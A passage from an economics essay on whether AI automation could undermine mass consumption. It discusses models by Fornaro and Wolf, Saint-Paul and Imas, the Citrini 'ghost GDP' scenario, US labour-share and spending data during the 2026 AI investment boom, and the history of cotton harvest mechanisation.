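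Keeping everyone employed requires real wages to fall at first, because firms want fewer workers at the existing wage when machines take over tasks. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so real wages fall through higher prices. A central bank could face rapid productivity growth, a weak job market and inflation at once. If it fought the inflation, unemployment would rise. Workers also consume less in the early years of the boom, and their consumption recovers only after firms have built enough new machines to raise output.

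The problem reverses once the investment boom ends. Workers' smaller share of income then holds back demand, and the central bank needs lower interest rates than before. If rates reach zero and demand is still too weak, the economy falls into a slump. This happens in Fornaro and Wolf's example, but they assume that safe bonds initially paid only about 0.5 per cent after inflation. A country that started with higher rates would have more room to cut.

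They recommend that governments subsidise wages or cut taxes on labour, at capitalists' expense, to maintain demand while automation goes ahead. This lowers what firms pay for workers, which holds down prices, and it raises the incomes of people who spend most of what they get. An automation tax in the same economy would give up part of the 10 per cent gain to prevent a slump that the central bank might be able to prevent with a smaller loss.

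### "Ghost GDP"

Citrini Research, which writes about investment, published a much more dramatic scenario in February 2026. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (Albrecht, 2026) describes the scenario, which is set in 2028. AI has taken over much white-collar work, companies have collapsed, people have defaulted on their mortgages and unemployment has reached 10 per cent. Citrini used the term "ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. It also described a spiral "with no natural brake", in which layoffs reduce spending and firms respond by buying more AI and laying off more people. Share prices fell in the week that the scenario spread.

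The economist Brian Albrecht replied that ghost GDP cannot exist, because every dollar of output is a dollar of income for somebody. In Citrini's scenario, labour's share of income falls from 56 to 46 per cent. Those ten points go to owners, who spend some of the money and save the rest, and their savings pay for investment. The large technology companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

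Albrecht is right that the accounts balance, but they also balance in a depression, at a lower level of income. In Fornaro and Wolf's slump, too, every dollar of output is somebody's income. Albrecht's argument also moves from saving to investment, the step that Keynes and Kalecki disputed.

Albrecht also argued that consumer spending cannot collapse while investment booms, and quoted another economist's remark that investing in AI makes sense only if people have income to buy what it produces. Albrecht's claim is too strong, because Tugan-Baranovsky's tables show that investment can boom while consumer spending collapses, as long as owners keep ordering machines. The remark is better understood as a reason owners might stop ordering them, which would make the downturn worse.

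He argues that falling prices slow the spiral. When AI makes a service cheaper, people can buy more of it or spend what they save on something else. He gives the example of cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and the number of tellers rose. That number has since fallen as customers have moved to banking on their phones, so the new demand lasted for decades but wasn't permanent.

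Falling prices are a weaker brake when people owe money. If someone's salary and prices both fall by a fifth, they can buy as much food as before, but their mortgage payment stays the same. Citrini's story of defaults is therefore more plausible than its ghost GDP. Albrecht accepts that financial panics and downward spirals happen, but objects that Citrini gave no specific reason why the usual brakes would fail. He also doubts the speed of the collapse, since about half of American employees work in fields such as health care, construction and government, where a manager cannot replace staff in the middle of a budget year.

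Albrecht found evidence of new demand in Citrini's own scenario, in which AI agents book travel, compare insurance policies and trade with one another, and AI use grows tenfold in a year. He reasonably objected that an economy with so much new activity is not stagnating. But an agent that buys data from another adds to sales without necessarily employing anyone, so such demand could keep firms in business and still leave the people they laid off without wages.

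## Saint-Paul's oligarchs: which owners need a mass market

AI agents may trade with one another, but they do not buy household goods or holidays, so owners who sell such things to millions of people have a reason to care what those people earn. The French economist Gilles Saint-Paul examines when this would lead owners to support redistribution. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025), the owners of mass-production technology, whom he calls oligarchs, hold all political power. Workers cannot vote for redistribution, so it happens only if some of the owners profit from it.

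### Necessities first

People in the model buy one unit of each good in a fixed order, from necessities towards luxuries, until their money runs out. Someone who gets richer adds the next good on the list rather than buying more bread. The list is continuous, so a person can buy 1.5 goods, which means getting 50% further along the list than someone who buys 1.

Anyone can make any good by an old method that costs $c_O$ per unit in ordinary labour. For each good, one owner also has a modern method that costs only $c_N$ per unit but needs a skilled staff, such as managers, however much the firm sells. The owner therefore needs a large market to cover this fixed cost. The owner charges $c_O$, the highest price that keeps out producers who use the old method.

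AI then does the skilled staff's work, which removes both the fixed cost and the extra pay that made them a middle class. Everyone now earns the same income $l$ from ordinary labour, which AI does not replace in this model.

Suppose the government taxes profits at rate $t$ and pays everyone an equal basic income $z$. Each good costs $c_O$, so workers can buy $n = (l + z)/c_O$ goods. The tax raises $t(c_O - c_N)$ on each of them, which gives $z = t(c_O - c_N)n$. Putting this into the first equation and solving for $n$ gives:

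$$n = \frac{l}{c_O(1 - t) + t\,c_N}$$

With $l = 1$, $c_O = 1$ and $c_N = 0.4$, workers buy 1 good with no tax and about 1.43 with a 50 per cent tax. The tax initially pays for a basic income of 0.30. People spend it on goods they could not afford before, which creates new profits to tax, and after many rounds the basic income reaches 0.43.

The maker of good 2 sells nothing to workers until they can afford it, and any tax beyond that point just reduces his profit. He therefore prefers the tax that makes $n$ equal 2, about 83 per cent. The makers of necessities (everything up to good 1) sell to the whole population whatever the tax, so they prefer no tax.

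### One decisive owner, or many lobbyists

The owners could instead restrict AI and keep the skilled jobs, an option Saint-Paul calls post-Fordism. To compare the two options, suppose that before AI half the workers were skilled and earned 2, the rest earned 1, and each firm paid 0.25 for its skilled staff. All amounts in the table are per worker.

| | Goods workers can buy | Profit of each necessity maker | Profit of the maker of good 2 | Total profits |
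|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI restricted | 2 (skilled) or 1 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| AI, no tax | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| AI, 50% tax | 1.43 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.43 |
| AI, 83% tax | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

If the maker of good 2 decides policy alone, he chooses AI with the 83 per cent tax. He earns twice as much as he would by restricting AI, because the basic income lets everyone buy his product, not just the skilled half. But if the government can't collect more than 50 per cent, he has no customers under AI, so he prefers to restrict it.

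Saint-Paul proves that when there are two levels of skill, a decisive owner restricts AI only if the government cannot tax enough. When skills vary continuously, his proof covers only owners near the two ends of the range of mass-produced goods, but a numerical search found no exceptions in between. He also suggests that a ban might be harder to evade than a tax, because an owner can avoid paying tax while others pay it, but under a ban he can't produce anything without paying his skilled staff.

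An owner who decides the tax would not reliably support mass consumption, either. The maker of good 1.5 would set the tax at about 56 per cent, just enough for people to buy his own product, and the makers of goods between 1.5 and 2 would go out of business.

The outcome is different if owners compete by lobbying. Each offers a politician money for a particular decision, and the politician chooses the decision with the highest total offer. In the example, allowing AI without a tax raises each necessity maker's profit by 0.25 and lowers each luxury maker's by only 0.05. The necessity makers easily outbid the luxury makers, so the politician allows AI. In general, the policy with the highest total profits wins.

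Lobbyists therefore restrict AI when they expect too much redistribution, whereas a decisive luxury maker restricts it when he expects too little. In the example, total profits under AI fall below 0.40 once the tax exceeds about 56 per cent. At a tax of 60 per cent, each necessity maker would earn 0.24 under AI, less than the 0.35 he earns with skilled staff, so he would pay to keep AI out. If lobbying also sets the tax, the tax is zero and factories make only necessities.

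Saint-Paul found that the luxury makers can win if each owner values being in business, apart from any profit. In the example, restricting AI keeps twice as many owners in business, so if each values being in business at more than 0.20, together they will pay enough to block AI whatever the tax. Owners' pride in their companies could therefore preserve the middle class even when the profit motive alone would not.

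This is a theory of what owners would want, and there is little evidence that they think this way. Saint-Paul mentions the 2023 call by Elon Musk and hundreds of experts for a pause in AI development, but that letter warned of risks to society, not of a future shortage of customers.

### What the result depends on

Saint-Paul assumes that owners are too few for their purchases to support mass production of anything. They still spend all their profits, on luxuries that workers make by the old method. In the example with no tax, only 40 per cent of the workforce's labour goes into goods for the workers, and the other 60 per cent goes into goods for the owners. There is no unemployment, and all the goods are sold. The "collapse" in Saint-Paul's title refers to the loss of a mass market for everything above necessities.

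The assumption is reasonable for handbags but much less reasonable for machines. One company that orders a million chips can cover a chip factory's fixed costs just as a million households can. The owners in Saint-Paul's model never place such orders because the model has no investment.

The model also ties each owner to one product. If the maker of good 2 could sell his company and buy shares in a bakery, he would no longer need a middle class. Large investors already own parts of hundreds of companies, and someone with an equal stake in every firm would care only about total profits. Those are highest with no tax, because when the government takes a dollar from owners and gives it to workers, the whole dollar comes back as sales, but 40 cents of it pays for the labour in the goods. The owners therefore disagree about redistribution partly because the model doesn't let them diversify.

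Saint-Paul's account of politics may understate the importance of another assumption, that only the existing owner of each modern method can use AI with it. This keeps prices at 1 even though costs have fallen to 0.4. If competitors could copy the method and the software, they would push the price down towards 0.4. At 0.4, workers could buy 2.5 goods without a basic income, as many as they could buy if the government taxed away all profit.

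Saint-Paul deliberately leaves out voters, who would tax profits simply to receive the money, because he wanted to know whether business would ever impose such a tax on itself. Real owners face pressure from voters as well as their own business interests. His lobbying model implies that if voters could force a high tax on the profits from AI, makers of necessities might try to stop AI to avoid the tax.

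Workers in the model also keep their wages for ordinary labour. If machines replaced that labour too, $l$ would be zero, and by the formula people could buy nothing, whatever the tax rate, because the only profits to tax come from selling to them. A basic income would then need another source of funding, such as a tax on land or on what owners sell to each other.

### Owners who have had enough

Saint-Paul's owners can always find another luxury to buy. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* (Imas, 2026) considers owners whose wants are limited. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, begins with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner eats 10 of each a day and wants no more. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing, and the owners want only 200 of the 10,000 items the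 machines could produce each day.

In his numerical example, workers receive 60 per cent of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 cents. On average, people therefore spend 62 cents of each extra dollar. They also spend a basic amount of 38 whatever their income, so output is 38/(1 − 0.62), or 100.

AI then cuts the labour share to 5 per cent and prices by 30 per cent. Average spending out of an extra dollar drops to 23.5 cents. Most people already have enough, so lower prices raise the basic amount only to 40. Output falls to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52, a drop of nearly 48 per cent.

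The result is very sensitive to that last assumption. With the same spending habits, the labour share at which output starts to shrink depends on how far the basic amount rises:

| Basic spending after prices fall (38 before) | Output shrinks if the labour share drops below |
|---|---|
| 40 | 57% |
| 50 | 43% |
| 60 | 29% |
| 70 | 14% |
| 80 | 0% |

If cheaper goods led people to roughly double their basic spending, output would not shrink even if workers earned nothing. It is hard to say whether they would. Imas uses artificial light as an example of a want with a limit. Its price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, but nobody bought 40,000 times as much. He also points out, however, that people who had enough light went on to buy air conditioning, foreign travel and video games.

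For output to fall, unspent income must also fail to become investment. In a version of the model with investment, investment would have to rise from 15 per cent of output to more than half to keep output at 100. Imas thinks this is unrealistic unless there are many more profitable things to build. If interest rates cannot fall far enough to raise investment that much, output drops to about 37.

Imas thinks advanced AI will probably not make the economy shrink. For it to shrink, labour income would have to collapse with no other work for people to move into, the rich would have to run out of things to want, their savings would have to stay out of investment, and governments would have to do nothing. He finds it hard to believe that all of this would happen together, and expects weak demand to slow growth rather than reverse it. In an interview with Patel, he called the conditions "pretty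 improbable" and said that owners' wants would have to reach a hard limit, not just weaken gradually.

Imas is confident partly because he expects that, before output falls very far, public pressure will produce something like a national investment fund that pays everyone a dividend. In Saint-Paul's model the public cannot exert any pressure, and a country whose workers had lost their influence might be closer to that model than to today's democracies. Imas also warns that GDP would be a poor measure of the harm, because most people could lose their incomes while the economy kept growing.

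Patel objected that owners with human-level AI would be crazy not to want to build more data centres. That is a good reason to doubt the slump, but it raises Luxemburg's old question of who the data centres would be for.

### What owners want income for

Economists usually assume that people save to spend later, or to let their children spend. Carroll (1998), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, concluded that these motives can't explain how much the richest households save. He thought the simplest explanation that fits is that they want wealth for itself or for what it brings while they keep it, such as power and social status.

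But owners who want to be rich do not necessarily order machines. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, wealth-loving capitalists at first spend only about 1 cent a year out of each extra dollar of wealth, which is partly why automation can cause a slump.

Spending on status can do even less for producers. An owner who wants the best beach house on the coast has to buy it from another owner, and the purchase moves money between them without producing anything. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) analyses how automation affects the price of things in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose machine-made goods become 90 per cent cheaper. If people buy five times as many, they spend half as much on them as before and use the savings to bid up the price of land. If they buy twenty times as many, they spend twice as much and land gets cheaper. Once people have all the machine-made goods they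 want, each person's share of the scarce things depends on their purchasing power and how much of those things they already own. A family that owns its home is then much safer than one that rents, even if neither has a wage.

Some owners do want to build. Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who could have Meta pay out its profits for him to spend but prefers to let his wealth grow while the company builds data centres. Trammell added that people like this may eventually own most of the economy because they save the most. If two owners start with equal fortunes, and one fortune grows by 8 per cent a year and the other by 3, the first owner will have 91 per cent of their combined wealth after fifty years. That owner's wants would then mainly determine what the economy produces.

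Imas was less sure, because rich industrialists have usually wanted admiration, and many ended up building libraries. Returns also fall as capital piles up, which makes spending more attractive. Trammell and Patel replied that great fortunes used to break up because their owners died and left them to wasteful heirs or to foundations that spent the money. Longer lives, or trusts with firm instructions to keep investing, could prevent this. Only a few owners would need to keep reinvesting, so evidence about how rich people typically behave does not settle the question.

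An unlimited want need not be greedy, either. Trammell mentioned people who compete for religious or political influence, and utilitarians who would use the energy of the stars to create as many happy beings as possible. Such a utilitarian would care about other people's welfare but would not need them as customers.

These owners may need workers' savings for a while, even if they do not need workers as customers. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, define "automation breakaway" as the point at which savings from machine and AI income alone can finance further automation. Suppose continued automation requires investment of 20 a year. If owners receive 40 of an output of 100 and save two-fifths of it, they have 16 to invest and need another 4 from workers. If automation raises their income to 55, they save 22 and no longer need workers'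 savings. This holds even if total output falls to 95, because the financing depends on how much income goes to people who invest it.

Automation can also undermine itself before it reaches that point. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young workers' savings pay for the country's capital. As software gradually makes programmers less valuable, wages fall and people save less. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 per cent and then falls to 4.2 per cent below its starting level, while the capital stock shrinks by 65 per cent. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off. Owners who want to invest without limit would make such a decline less likely, although workers might still gain nothing.

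Elon Musk's pay illustrates several of these motives today. According to *Musk's pay under a SpaceX-Tesla merger* (Kirkham, 2026), some of his SpaceX shares have value for him only if the company raises its market value and settles a million people on Mars. Others depend on enormous data centres in space. Neither project needs ordinary people on Earth to buy anything, except where their purchases fund it.

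But the pay plan is weak evidence that Musk wants Mars more than power. The company gave him the votes attached to those shares immediately, so he reached 85 per cent control before meeting any target. Several pay experts told Kirkham that control was the real purpose, and one called the plan "just a marketing document". In 2025 Musk said he wanted more votes at Tesla because he worried that shareholders might remove him after he had built an "enormous robot army".

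Musk's fortune still depends partly on a mass market. Tesla sells cars to households, and his pay targets at the company include selling a million humanoid robots and putting a million robotaxis on the road. Factories could buy the robots, but the taxis will need passengers who can afford the fare.

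## The United States in the AI investment boom

Tesla's taxis will need paying passengers, but spending can grow for some time while pay falls behind. In 2025 and 2026, American companies built data centres on an enormous scale and shareholders spent some of their gains, while workers received the smallest share of national income on record. Consumption therefore depends less on wages than it did, though economists disagree about how much less, and AI explains only part of the change.

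### The labour share at a record low

The official labour share was 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, down from averages of 62.4 per cent in the 1980s and 61.7 per cent in the 1990s, according to S&P Global (2026). For much of the postwar period it stayed near 63 per cent, according to Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It fell in the 2000s and again after the pandemic.

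The Commerce Department has a broader measure, which gives employees' pay and benefits as a share of all income the economy generates. It peaked at about 58 per cent in 1970 and had fallen to 49.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. The year 2026 is likely to be the only one since 1929 in which employees got less than half. If they still got 58 per cent, they would receive about $2.8 trillion more a year.

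Neither figure cleanly separates income from work and income from ownership. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that self-employed people earn as much per hour as employees, and counts anything else they make as a return on capital. The Commerce Department treats much of what partners in law firms and hedge funds earn as profit, because these firms pass their profits to the owners, who pay the tax themselves. More firms have adopted this structure in recent decades, which lowers the measured labour share even if nobody's work or income changes. Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning research group, thinks this is only part of the explanation.

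The economist Dean Baker, in *Actually, the Labor Share Has Not Been Declining*, disputed that labour's share of income had fallen over the long run. He looked only at corporations and subtracted depreciation, the value equipment loses as it wears out, from their output. Workers received 67.7 per cent of the remainder in 1947 and 67.8 per cent in 2023.

Depreciation affects measures of labour's share of output because modern equipment wears out quickly. Suppose a company produces $100 of goods, pays $60 in wages and spends $10 replacing old machines. Its workers get 60 per cent of gross output and 67 per cent of net output, the $90 left after replacement spending. If the company switches to computers with shorter lives, it might pay $57 in wages and spend $15 on replacements. The workers' gross share falls to 57 per cent while their net share stays at 67 per cent, and the owners keep $28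 instead of $30.

Baker's figures give good reason to doubt a steady decline since the 1940s, but they end in 2023 and so cannot explain what has happened since. Corporate profits before tax reached a record 13.2 per cent of domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 9 per cent in the year before the pandemic. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) reports that Michael Feroli of JPMorgan also found an unusually high rate of return on capital since the pandemic. Faster depreciation alone would not raise what owners earn on each dollar of capital, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

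### Consumption that has outrun pay

Baker has since compared pay with consumption instead of output. Wilkins reports in *Tech CEOs Say AI Is Ushering in an Age of Abundance* that labour compensation equalled 75 to 76 per cent of consumption from 2013 until the pandemic, but was below 72 per cent by the second half of 2025. To restore the old ratio without a pay rise, households would have to cut their consumption by about $1 trillion a year, or 3.0 per cent of GDP.

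Pensioners and shareholders also buy things, so this does not mean that workers spent $1 trillion more than they earned. The ratio falls whenever those groups' spending grows faster than pay. It fell by only about a twentieth, so wages remain by far the largest source of household spending. The gap has probably widened since. Employees' pay was 51.4 per cent of domestic income in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026). A year later it was almost two percentage points lower, while consumption had stayed at about 68 per cent of GDP.

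Baker thinks rising share prices are paying for much of the gap and that most people would be better off if the AI bubble burst soon. *消費與勞動薪資脫鉤*, 黃's Chinese-language account of Baker's essay, explains his comparison of the economy to a bath with two taps, one for the rich and one for ordinary workers. If both run too fast, the bath overflows, which represents inflation. If the rich spend less, the government can open the workers' tap by cutting interest rates or spending more on health care, education and childcare.

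There would certainly be room for new federal spending in a recession. But share prices could fall in a week, whereas Congress would have to agree on the spending, and many workers could lose their jobs before it did.

### Who does the spending

Moody's Analytics, a research firm, estimates that the richest tenth of Americans account for about half of consumer spending, a figure newspapers often report. It also estimates that the richest fifth's share rose from 55 per cent in 2019 to 59 per cent in 2025. *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy* (Pringle, 2026) reports a calculation by Mark Zandi, the firm's chief economist, that the richest fifth's spending grew by 4 per cent after inflation in the year to early 2026 while everyone else's did not grow.

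Moody's estimates this spending indirectly, by subtracting an estimate of each group's saving from an estimate of its income. *Would America be in recession without the super-rich?*, an Economist article in Hindustan Times, identifies a weakness in the saving estimate. Moody's assumes that a group that owned 70 per cent of shares in the last survey, in 2022, has made 70 per cent of share purchases since. But new buyers may differ from existing owners, and many people on low incomes have started to trade shares on their phones.

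An error in estimated saving causes an error in estimated spending. Suppose the richest tenth receive $45 of every $100 of income. If they are estimated to save $5 and spend $40 but really save $15, they spend only $30, a quarter less than estimated.

The alternative is to ask people what they spend, as the government does every year. Economists at Barclays adjusted these surveys for rich people's reluctance to answer and concluded that the richest fifth accounted for just over a third of spending, a share that had barely changed in decades. Card payments also show no lasting difference in spending growth between rich households and others. However, the survey results are several years old, and they leave out much of the health care that employers and the government buy for people.

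Zandi has conceded that his estimate may be too high, according to Parkiet's *Przepaść majątkowa w USA nigdy nie była większa*. Everyone else's consumption amounts to about 27 per cent of GDP if the richest fifth do 60 per cent of the spending, and about 44 per cent if they do 35 per cent. Mass consumption is an enormous market in either case, but at 27 per cent of GDP it would be much less important to producers as a whole than total household consumption suggests.

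The top fifth of households starts at an income of roughly $175,000 to $200,000 a year, which two nurses or a single software engineer can earn in an expensive city. Much of this group's spending therefore comes from salaries rather than from owning capital, and AI could threaten those salaries too.

### Spending from share gains

The richest fifth own almost 90 per cent of shares and mutual funds. When share prices rise, owners feel richer and spend some of the gain, which economists call the wealth effect. Baker uses the conventional estimate of 3 cents of extra spending a year for each extra dollar of shares in *Mysteries Of The AI Bubble*, published in Eurasia Review. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute uses 2 cents, and the Harvard economist Jason Furman has suggested the effect since the pandemic has been only 1 cent.

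A 30 per cent fall in American share prices would destroy about $24 trillion of wealth. The estimates imply very different losses of consumption:

| Spending per dollar of shares | Fall in yearly consumption | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | $720 billion | 2.2% |
| 2 cents | $480 billion | 1.5% |
| 1 cent | $240 billion | 0.7% |

Furman argues that consumption is not unusually high as a share of GDP, even though stock prices have risen enormously. Baker replies that some of the spending expected from those gains may have gone into housing. Since the pandemic, the cost of buying a home has risen about 20 per cent more than rents. National accounts treat a house purchase as investment, but buyers may regard their larger mortgage payments as ordinary spending. Counting the extra cost as consumption would add $530 billion a year and bring the wealth effect closer to 3 cents on the dollar.

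Baker may be right about how shareholders behave, but most of the higher price of an existing house goes to its previous owner. Furman's smaller figure could therefore be the better guide to what makers of furniture or cars would lose in a crash, unless falling house prices also stopped construction.

According to Krugman's *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, AI-related companies made up almost half the value of the S&P 500 before their share prices fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. A household that sold some of these shares in September and bought a new kitchen added to consumption without anyone's wages rising first. This spending brought money into the loop from outside and helped pay the kitchen fitters' wages.

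### Data centres and their customers

Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, Fortune reported in October. Their combined spending could reach $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. That would equal more than 2 per cent of American GDP, although some of the money is spent in other countries and some on things like warehouses.

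The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* estimates that AI investment and the extra consumption from rising share prices together add more than a percentage point to GDP growth. Bivens's *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending* describes the stock market as one of the two main channels, alongside building and equipping data centres.

AI investment adds less to American output than the amount spent because much of the equipment is imported. Net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, rose from about $50 billion a year through 2023 to an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*). When a company imports a $1 million server, investment rises by $1 million and net exports fall by the same amount, so GDP does not change. In Kalecki's full equation, profits do not change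 either, because the trade deficit subtracts what the investment adds.

Mass consumption paid for many of the first data centres. Meta and Alphabet earned their money mainly from advertising, which companies pay for because ordinary people see it and buy things. Amazon earned much of its money from shoppers and from companies that rent its computers. The boom resembles Tugan-Baranovsky's economy in that owners order machines from one another, but these companies, the largest buyers, did not get their money from one another.

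In *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman 2026), the economist Jared Bernstein says that companies at first paid for much of the AI buildout from their own cash flow but now borrow much more. He thinks AI is probably a bubble because spending is so far above what the companies can plausibly expect to earn.

AI companies also fund their own customers. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, which uses Nvidia's chips to provide it.

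Such deals can mislead investors. In a simplified example, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it on computing from a cloud company, which spends it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, but nobody outside the three companies has bought anything. If the chips cost $4 billion to make, the chipmaker has in effect exchanged $4 billion of labour and materials for shares in the developer. That exchange is sensible if the developer later finds enough customers, but if the developer fails, the chipmaker will have received nothing of lasting value for its chips, despite the sales it reported.

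The commitments have since grown much larger. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it disclosed $657 billion of infrastructure deals with companies including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, according to Common Dreams' *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?*. Anthropic has to pay $498 billion of this even if it never uses the computers. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, so it will need far more revenue, or more money from investors, to meet these commitments.

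The former labour secretary Robert Reich (2026), in *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, asks where that revenue will come from if AI destroys the jobs of the middle class. His question extends Reuther's reply about robots and cars to a whole economy. Sales to businesses partly answer it, since a bank can replace its clerks with AI without needing the clerks to buy the AI. But the bank still makes its money from people with savings and mortgages, and most other businesses that use AI also sell to households or supply firms that do. Investors are therefore betting largely on future sales to the same mass market, whatever they expect to happen to wages.

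They could also lose that bet even if AI succeeds. Furman pointed out that a customer who finds one AI model too expensive can easily switch to another. If competition holds down prices, much of the benefit will go to the people and firms that use AI, unlike in Saint-Paul's model, where each owner keeps a monopoly.

### Few layoffs and little hiring

Building data centres takes many electricians, welders and labourers. Goldman Sachs estimated that construction related to data centres had added 319,000 jobs above the previous trend. The bank also counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. So far, the boom may have created more construction jobs than companies say they have cut because of AI, though the new jobs last only while construction continues.

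The 208,000 layoffs come to about 5,000 a month. American employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in September 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Companies therefore blame AI for roughly one layoff in 300. The count depends on what they choose to announce. A company with falling sales may attribute its layoffs to new technology, while another may replace people with AI and call it restructuring. The count also excludes anyone whom a company decided not to hire.

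Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, well below the 10 per cent in Citrini's scenario for 2028. But hiring had stalled, and employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added that month. An economy like this is harder on people looking for a first job than on those who keep theirs.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, provides the best-known evidence on young workers. It uses payroll records for millions of Americans and compares jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same company, so that a bad year for the company would affect both groups. From late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly.

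That age pattern fits the idea that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than experience. The timing fits less well, because the fall began around the release of ChatGPT, before most companies had done much with it. Interest rates were also rising, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. Comparing jobs within a company removes the effect of a general hiring freeze, but not the effect of a freeze that applies mainly to junior programmers.

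Lower immigration is another reason for slow job growth. The number of foreign-born workers fell by between 1.1 and 1.4 million after January 2025, according to an estimate in UA.News' *Labor's share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%* (2026). When fewer people are looking for work, employment can stop growing without unemployment rising. So far, the unemployment rate of 4.0 per cent fits this explanation better than it fits mass displacement. Goldman analysts expect that AI could displace 6 to 7 per cent of jobs as companies adopt it, or roughly 10 million people, which would be visible in the statistics.

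### How much AI explains

The labour share depends on hourly pay $w$, output per hour $q$ and the price $p$ of each unit of output:

$$\text{labour share} = \frac{w}{p\,q}$$

In the year to the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay in American businesses rose by 3.6 per cent, output per hour by 2.1 per cent and prices by 4.7 per cent, according to preliminary figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The labour share therefore fell by about 3 per cent, or nearly two percentage points. Pay linked to consumer prices and productivity, as in the Treaty of Detroit, would have risen by nearly 6 per cent.

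Productivity growth of 2.1 per cent is the average since 1947, so the fall can be explained without an AI breakthrough. Prices rose faster than pay, partly because of expensive oil, and businesses kept the difference. Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the record profit margins mostly came before the AI boom, from a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment.

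The longer decline also began too early for generative AI to have caused it. In S&P Global's figures, the average labour share since 2020 was about 7 points lower than in the 1980s, and the latest figure is another 2.5 points lower. Companies had bought cheaper goods from China and used computers to produce more with fewer workers. Very productive "superstar" firms had gained market share, unions had lost members, and governments had cut taxes on capital. Researchers have not agreed on how much each contributed, and some reinforced one another. For example, a manufacturer that can move production to China has less to fear from a strike. Liberty Street Economics found that the fall since the pandemic resembles earlier ones in how it follows the business cycle and in how much of it comes from activity moving between parts of the economy.

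AI could still be lowering the labour share without destroying many jobs. Loukas Karabarbounis of the University of Minnesota points out that AI can do some of the tasks of highly paid people. A computer science graduate may still find work, but at a lower salary than before. This would be hard to see in layoff or unemployment figures.

The clearest effect so far is on profits. Information technology companies recently earned about 30 per cent of profits in the S&P 500, up from less than 20 per cent before the pandemic, and demand for AI equipment produced much of the increase. These companies employ few people for what they earn. In 2025 Alphabet made about six times as much profit as Walmart with fewer than a tenth as many employees. As more of the economy's profit comes from companies like Alphabet, labour's share of income falls even if no company cuts pay.

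## The mechanical cotton picker

Cotton planters in the American South stopped needing most of their workers in the twenty-five years after the Second World War. What happened to those workers is evidence of what can happen to people whom owners no longer need. The AI boom cannot yet provide such evidence, because American employers still need most of their workers. Many of the cotton workers belonged to Black families who could not vote, and they lost their work in the cotton fields in the same years that Black southerners won civil and voting rights.

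### Why planters wanted people to stay

Under sharecropping, a landowner typically provided land, a cabin, seed, a mule and credit for food, and a family gave him about half the cotton it grew. The landowner kept the accounts. If the crop sold for $600, the family's share was $300. If the family owed $260 for food and supplies, it ended the year with $40.

Cotton ripens over two or three months, and rain or dirt quickly lowers its value, so planters needed many pickers at times they couldn't predict exactly. Heinicke and Grove (2005), in *Labor Markets, Regional Diversity, and Cotton Harvest Mechanization*, describe year-long contracts as insurance for both sides. The planter had pickers living beside the fields, and the contracted family had some protection against unemployment.

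White southerners in power worked hard to keep these people in place. The economic historian Gavin Wright argues that they deliberately withheld education from those who might otherwise have left (summarised in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*, Heinicke and Grove, 2008). Poll taxes, literacy tests and violence kept most Black southerners from voting. In the 1930s southern members of Congress resisted the new federal welfare programmes. *Labor Costs, Paternalism, and Loyalty in Southern Agriculture* (Alston and Ferrie, 1985) concludes that these members wanted farm labour to stay cheap and dependent on landlords.

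The workers did have a little bargaining power. A planter who wanted a family to stay, and to work hard without constant supervision, might pay its doctor's bills or protect it from white violence. *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South* (Alston and Ferrie, 1993) treats this as an unwritten contract in which workers exchanged faithful service for favours. But a planter's protection was valuable largely because workers had so few rights, so planters had another reason to oppose giving them more.

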